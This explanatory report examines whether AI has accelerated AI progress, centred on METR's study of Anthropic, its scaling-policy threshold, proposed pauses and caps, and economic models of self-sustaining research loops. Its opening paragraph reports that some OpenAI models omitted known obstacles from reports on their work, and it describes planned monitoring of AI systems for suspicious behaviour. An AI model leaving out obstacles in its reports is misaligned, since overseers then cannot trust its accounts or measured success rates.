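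Inside a company, a false success may be harder to notice. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a classifier relies on such reports, the measured success rate could rise because the reports are less honest. People would have to check a random sample of finished tasks, including the code and data, to find out how often the classifier is wrong.

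## Whether AI has made AI progress faster

Figures on how much work AI does don't show whether a company's models improve faster as a result. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt to find out. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause.

### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for its internal models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), records of how efficient its training methods had become, headcounts, code counts and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, says METR also saw forecasts for a future model and documents on research AI had done autonomously. In a few cases, Anthropic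 withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The scores covered three recent models that the public has never used. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and they finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

In return, Anthropic could black out any non-public information. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the removed material, and the conclusions did depend on it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

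### Two slopes on one index

METR's main published measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale. Anthropic also uses internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

Plotting the scores against time gives a rising line, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. METR compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope since:

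acceleration factor = slope since October 2025 ÷ slope before October 2025

In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a change in pace with invented numbers. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled. That factor of two does not show how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will come out.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, Anthropic's progress over the last year would have taken about two years. METR also considered the interviews and the unpublished data, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

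METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still gave a factor of around two, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. But Thomas points out that the estimates from these methods span a wider range than the confidence interval. The interval covers only chance variation within one method.

### From faster progress to its cause

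The computing power Anthropic uses to train its models has been growing since before October 2025, so the earlier slope already includes the effect of that growth. Training compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had started growing faster, and METR is confident that this was not the cause. Companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell how much that contributed.

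Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have made progress faster. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that they cannot explain why the acceleration lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it considers this number very uncertain.

The 80% refers to the acceleration, which is only part of Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI would therefore make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. This assumes that the effects of different causes simply add up, which they may not, since AI can also help people make better use of new data or chips.

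Little of the evidence for the 80% is public. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had sped up work in their areas a lot, and one described people giving Claude ten ideas at once to see which worked. They also reported early signs of autonomous research in several parts of the training process, although METR understands that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions on its own. The timing is weak evidence. Rodriguez points out that the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but METR thinks other causes were important in the same period.

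Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR itself says. Even METR, which saw everything, found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

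### Why staff polls of twelvefold gains count for little

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and faster employees do not speed up the whole company by the same factor, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

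METR (2026) had already made similar criticisms in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, where it objected to a staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value, since people may use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate, progress would not be twelve times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose that 1% more research labour raises the pace of progress by 0.3%, which economists call an elasticity of 0.3. If AI has the same effect as multiplying the labour by 12, the pace rises by a factor of 12^0.3, or about 2.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise by a factor of about 3.5. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's result but don't confirm it, because nobody knows the elasticity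 well enough.

Estimates that don't rely on polls are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast in early 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

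### What a change of slope can hide

The result depends partly on where the trend line is split. In spring 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calculated the slopes of its index for several break points. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before and 28.8 after, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, the slopes were 15.7 and 67.4, a factor of 4.3, but the second slope was based on only two months of progress. METR had about a year of data after its break, so its estimate is much steadier.

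Looking at the chart first also makes it easy to find a break. To guard against this, Epoch AI compared several shapes in its April 2026 study of AI progress, including a straight line, a line with a break and curves that steepen gradually. In its broken-line method, a break counts only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Epoch found an acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Such models first appeared in late 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. A new training method can evidently make measured progress much faster without AI doing most of the research.

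A one-off jump can also look like a steeper trend. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large training run adds 8 points, the index rises by 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rise. The next year, without another such run, it rises by 15 again. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks something like this happened with Mythos, which came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. According to Rodriguez, the factor falls to about 1.4 when Ord allows for the jump.

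Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute. A company's computing power can grow steadily while the amount used to train its models rises in steps, because not every new model comes from a record-sized training run. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.7 also fit his explanation. It came out after Mythos Preview but scored only about 1 point above the old trend, compared with almost 6 points for Mythos Preview.

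Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence it could not publish, rather than on the scores. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders cannot check it, and the published scores alone are consistent with both explanations. Future models should make it easier to tell which is correct, and if they improve at the old rate from the new level, Ord will have been right.

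METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger even if the present pace is ordinary for the industry. Anthropic's acceleration is smaller when its models are compared with rival models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, hoping to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

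Finally, the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Agents do best on such tasks, and AI companies can train models on them, so the pace on open-ended work may have changed less. The index can also miss progress. AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

### Public measures that show less acceleration

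Epoch's public index shows no recent doubling in the pace of AI progress. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the start of September 2026, close to the 15 points a year that Epoch measured for April 2024 to the end of 2025.

This is compatible with METR's result for two reasons. Epoch tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic can speed up while the frontier advances at the same rate. Epoch also measures only models that outsiders can test, which excludes Anthropic's newest ones. Mowshowitz notes that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. But if Anthropic was mainly catching up with its rivals, METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is probably too high.

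Other public measures are also hard to interpret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found in spring 2026 that METR's time horizons were still close to their earlier trend. The combined revenue of leading AI companies was growing faster, at 8 times a year in early 2026 compared with 4.7 times in 2025. But Anthropic had long been growing at about 10 times a year and OpenAI at only 3 to 4 times. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does.

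The writer Ramez Naam raised another objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, without the acceleration that benchmark scores might suggest. If he is right, AI may be improving much faster at tests than at research. His argument is about OpenAI, so it does not directly contradict a finding about Anthropic. OpenAI also later reported a rise in unaided success rates, which is some evidence against his reading.

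The table compares the main estimates. The figures from Anthropic's system cards, which are its reports on new models, come from Mowshowitz.

| Estimate | What it covers | Present pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | Anthropic's models | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | About 1.7 |
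| METR, benchmark scores | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | Scores, interviews and unpublished data | About 2 (1.3–3) |
| Ord | Anthropic's scores, with Mythos as a one-off jump | About 1.4 |
| Epoch's public index | Best public model from any company | About 1 |

Anthropic's figures are compatible with METR's. In September, Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling, and its estimate of at least 1.5 allows a higher value. METR's 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR included newer models. Ord and METR interpret largely the same scores differently, so they cannot both be right about the slope.

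The evidence as a whole makes it likely that Anthropic's progress on checkable tasks has sped up and that AI is part of the reason. The evidence is much weaker on whether the speedup is a factor of 1.4 or 2, and on whether the whole industry has sped up.

### Two years of progress in one

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' capabilities, sets a threshold at 2. The threshold for automated research is reached if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. It is also reached if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

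*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for the second route. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy also applies if Anthropic only expects the doubling.

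In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than 2. METR reviewed a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's uncertainty was too large to distinguish a true factor of 1.97 from one of 2. By November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

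Anthropic's position changed across the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

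The day before that last filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Basing the decision on expected acceleration makes sense if benchmark results arrive too late, but it makes the decision harder to check, since Anthropic did not disclose how much acceleration it expects, from which models, or when. McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis from Anthropic within weeks of METR's study.

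The policy contains plans for this situation. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans stronger security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own.

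### Proposals to slow the loop

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 specialists to safety work and fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its infrastructure, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026).

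Anthropic now also waits 14 days before letting any newly trained model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. This gives people some time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The three unreleased models in METR's study finished training roughly one or two months apart. At that pace, the 14-day wait in Anthropic's own rule would delay the use of each model but largely preserve the loop in which each model helps build the next. The legal version's wait of 60 to 90 days would slow that loop much more, because the next model would often finish training before the previous one could begin to help with research.

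Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan depends on trusting the regulator, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would protect incumbents. A company that waits alone may also lose ground. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

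California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to propose new rules, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations followed on 18 November. They include independent testing of AI models, emergency shutdowns and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

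The cap would limit how much computing power a company may use for AI research done by AI systems, as Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would also have to disclose how much they use this way, according to the newspaper Al Bayan. None of this is law yet. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the recommendations.

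The cap's effect depends heavily on which research lawmakers count towards it. The state defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as happening without human input. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, so a cap on fully autonomous research alone would not affect most of that acceleration. A cap on all computing power for AI research assistants would affect it directly, but regulators would have to distinguish an agent that improves the next Claude from one that fixes an ordinary product, even when both run on the same model and write similar code.

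## When the research loop would sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, the research loop may not sustain itself. A loop sustains itself only if each round adds enough research capacity to make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary case in which AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

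If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Discoveries still get harder, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

### A model of the loop

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with an equation that economists often use for innovation. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and let E be research effort:

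growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ sets how much additional effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers. With A in place of E, the equation becomes:

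growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ ÷ β, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. Because r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research input doubles, researchers can estimate it from historical data.

This worked example uses β = 1, so λ equals r. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 that is 0.87 times as long, and with r = 0.7 it is 1.23 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

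| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 months | 2.3 months | 6.5 months | 30 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 months | 0.57 months | 0.29 months | 5.8 months |

A loop that fades can still be fast for a while. With r = 0.7, the first five doublings take about eight months and make the software 32 times as efficient. For a company or a government trying to keep up, the length of the first doubling could therefore matter as much as r.

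r also doesn't determine how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, because that depends on λ and β separately. Forethought in effect sets λ, rather than β, to 1. With r = 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% longer if β is 1.

Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 reaches infinite efficiency in less than eight months, which nobody expects to happen. There must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and r has to fall below 1 as the software approaches it. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all the research, but nobody knows where it is.

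The model also treats better AI as a larger number of equally good researchers. This could understate the effect of better AI because, as Chan and colleagues point out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. It could also overstate the effect, since a million copies of the same AI may all have the same bad ideas.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Forethought gives a crude example for algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical family of algorithms has become about 28% more efficient per year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by roughly 7% per year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though Forethought doesn't trust this estimate much.

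Epoch AI has made more careful estimates for several fields, measuring effort by the number of active researchers. For computer vision it found an r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Ho and Whitfill (2025) later found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, only one of those three estimates has an uncertainty range entirely above 1.

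These figures measure efficiency under past conditions, so Forethought adjusts them. It raises r by a factor of up to two for improvements made after the main training run, and perhaps by another factor of two because new AI systems can also do things that old ones couldn't do at all. That gives a range of about 1 to 4, which it then lowers to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers' computing power was growing every year when the past improvements were made. Davidson and colleagues report that Davidson and Houlden (2025) arrived at 1.2 after similar adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

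| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three areas of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 across all three |
| Forethought, before allowing for fixed computing power | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, after allowing for it | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

The adjustments are mostly judgement, and each could be larger than the gap between the original estimate and 1. Several of the estimates also share data or people. For example, Tom Davidson co-wrote both Forethought's report and the estimate of 1.2. The fact that most central values are slightly above 1 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate, which seems reasonable given such wide ranges.

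The data have other weaknesses. Counting the people who publish in a field leaves out those in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrows. Most estimates for AI also use training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of finished models.

If r stayed at the average Ho and Whitfill found, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. But they use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, while economists usually assume it less than doubles it. With the same r and a λ of 1, progress would take nearly two years to reach that pace.

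### Multiplying the elasticities around a loop

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) present a more general condition that also applies when people still do some of it. They trace a loop in which more efficient software produces more capable AI, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces more efficient software.

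Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities:

strength = (capability's response to efficiency) × (research effort's response to capability) × r

The last factor is the same r as before, but it now covers all research effort, including computing power. The loop sustains an acceleration if its strength is above 1, even if the number of people and chips stops growing. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step can hold back the whole loop. AI that writes excellent code adds little to the loop's strength if the experiments it codes have to wait for chips.

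Suppose that 1% more efficiency gives 0.6% more capability, that 1% more capability adds 0.5% to the research effort, and that r is 1. The strength is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.3. If hiring and new chips alone would make software improve at a rate of 1, the loop adds 0.3 to that. The extra 0.3 goes round the loop as well and adds 0.09, then 0.027, and so on. The total is:

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4

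AI therefore raises the pace of progress to about 1.4 times what it would otherwise be, but only while companies keep adding people and chips at the usual rate. If they stop, each round is smaller than the last and growth dies away. A loop with a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, and one of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast, but neither sustains itself. At a strength of 1 or more, the rounds no longer shrink, so their sum has no limit.

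By this formula, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled would correspond to a strength of about 0.5 if AI caused the whole speed-up. But the formula assumes that the strength has been constant for a long time, and at Anthropic it has probably been rising. The formula also shows why it could be hard to tell from the pace of progress alone how close the loop is to the threshold. Raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the speed-up from 1.4 to 2, while an equal rise from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it from 3.3 to 10.

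### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the numbers. For r, they assumed that the efficiency of training software and the research effort both triple each year. Because the two grow at the same rate, r is 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability, and making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

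There is almost no direct evidence of how much a point adds. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the staff poll in which Anthropic's researchers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with which Anthropic launched Claude Code. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The true figure should be lower, because the poll very probably overstates the gain and people's work is only part of what research needs. The headcount that OpenAI's researchers would give up implies a gain of about 1.7 times, or only about 3% per point.

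The threshold is uncertain. Some estimates put the yearly improvement in training software at tenfold rather than threefold. The value of r would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough to sustain the loop. But a tenfold improvement doesn't fit the other numbers well. It alone would add 15 points a year to the index, which is about the whole rise that Epoch observed, so the rapid growth in training compute would have contributed nothing.

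Because the 9% is an average, it also doesn't show whether the gain per point has changed recently. If AI had made researchers only 1.3 times as productive over the first eight points, the next eight would have had to add about 15% each to reach the fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loops are currently too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

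They published this calculation on 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR's study of Anthropic. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, but the calculation uses none of the confidential evidence that his colleagues saw. METR's study makes a weak loop less likely, since a strength near zero could hardly have doubled the pace, but it doesn't contradict the conclusion that the strength is below 1.

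### Narrow progress and growth spurts

The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, but that AI may not be good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help make software more efficient, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow loop could sustain itself while broad capabilities improved at an ordinary pace. AI might then become extremely good at optimising code and mathematics but remain mediocre at work where nobody can quickly check the result.

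Training data could be one cause of such a split. In AI research, an agent can change a training program, run it and learn from the outcome within hours, but Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may have to come from slower and more expensive real-world work.

Even the narrow loop could stop sustaining itself. If half of the computing power for training goes to steps that AI can't improve, then by Amdahl's law AI can at most double the overall efficiency of training. Some steps can also improve only so much. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates on the easier parts and then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

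METR saw something similar when it had an agent speed up NanoGPT, the training program for a small language model. The agent found its first improvements very cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Each 1% speedup cost about $2,500 when people did the work, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run, but it fits the experiments with self-editing agents, where the early changes also produced most of the gain.

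A capability measure can even go to infinity without AI becoming all-powerful. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives METR's time horizon as an example. The horizon would become infinite if a system never made a mistake on the kinds of computer tasks in the test. Such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### Several loops at once

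*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field speeds up research in the others. Its main result is that progress across the network can keep accelerating even if no single field could do so alone.

Two fields are enough to show how this works. One makes models cheaper to train, so that the same chips produce more capable AI. The other makes finished models cheaper to run, so that the same chips run more copies. Suppose that in each field, a 1% improvement raises the field's own rate of discovery by 0.7%, and the other's by 0.4%:

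| | Effect on research into training | Effect on research into running models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% cheaper training | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1% cheaper running | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Progress in each field slows if the other stands still, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, each field's rate of discovery rises by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%, and both accelerate. For a larger network, the same test uses the dominant eigenvalue of the table, which measures how much one trip through the network amplifies a change. The network accelerates whenever this eigenvalue is above 1, and in the two-field example it is 1.1.

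The result makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach than one would expect from the software loop alone. AI can also help design chips, and a company can spend revenue from better models on more computing power. Chan and colleagues report that, in the model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can lead to an explosion even if some tasks stay hard to automate. But nobody has measured most of the links between the fields.

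### The computing power objection

Research needs experiments as well as researchers. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

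Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant-elasticity formula. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If labour and computing power have equal weight, research output is:

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is zero, additional researchers are as useless without additional computing power as taxi drivers without taxis. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

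output = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labour raises output by a factor of 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero, so output can at most double. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a project in which half of the work can't be sped up. The table shows how much the limit depends on σ.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
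|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can keep the loop going on fixed computing power. If it is 0.8, the ceiling is high enough for a large but temporary speed-up. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but don't rule one out if experiments can stay small. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

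The size of the experiments matters because K really stands for the number of useful experiments a company can run. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time training becomes twice as efficient. K then grows along with L, and the ceiling keeps rising. But if an idea has to work on a model as large as the newest one before it counts as tested, K stays the same, because the company uses the gain in efficiency to make its newest model larger and each test takes as many chips as before.

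The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which Forethought takes as a sign that small experiments can replace many large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for large models, compared with 1.5 times for small ones. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale but only small gains at small scale. A researcher who tests such an idea only on small models could easily discard it. Past progress may therefore have depended on growing computing power, in which case estimates of r that give researchers all the credit are too high.

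Cunningham and colleagues mention a possible reply to this. Companies had more computing power every year, so they looked for algorithms that made good use of it. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at that scale, and might find them.

Forethought also argues that AI researchers could learn more from each experiment. With so much labour available, they could check every program for bugs before running it, think longer about which experiment would be most informative, and stop a run as soon as the answer was clear. In the example with σ = 0.5, making experiments twice as informative would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4. This would be a large gain, but it would happen only once unless AI kept getting better at choosing experiments. It also depends on skills that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. A system that can do all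 AI research would by definition have those skills, but the argument gives little reason to expect a strong loop before then.

AI researchers could also switch to work that needs fewer experiments, such as improving agent software or briefly training an existing model further. But gains from such work have tended to level off when the underlying model stayed the same.

An experiment inside an AI company could settle much of the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, they propose using AI agents in place of the additional people. Asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would cost even less.

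### The retraining objection

A new training idea helps the loop only after someone has trained a model with it, and a large training run can take three months or more. If every round of the loop needed such a run, there could be at most about four rounds a year, however clever the AI researchers were.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Each gain has to wait for the next model before it can contribute to research, but the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, as if even small gains contributed immediately. Ord shows that this makes the importance of generation time easy to miss.

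Suppose, for example, that the gain in each round equals the square of the current level, so that a system at level 1 gains 1 and a system at level 6 gains 36. With a new model every three months, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. If the same rule applied continuously, the level would reach infinity after three months. A fixed generation time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, as the objection holds, but growth can still be faster than exponential.

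For truly unlimited growth, the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit.

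Forethought argues that training runs could become shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Companies also have more reason to choose shorter runs when progress is fast, because a model that takes six months to train may be out of date when it is finished. Forethought therefore expects retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

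This works only while large efficiency gains keep coming, because any gain a company uses to shorten a training run can't also be used to make the model better. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get near zero. Some loops are already very short, such as an agent that edits its own prompts and tools in seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon run out of improvements.

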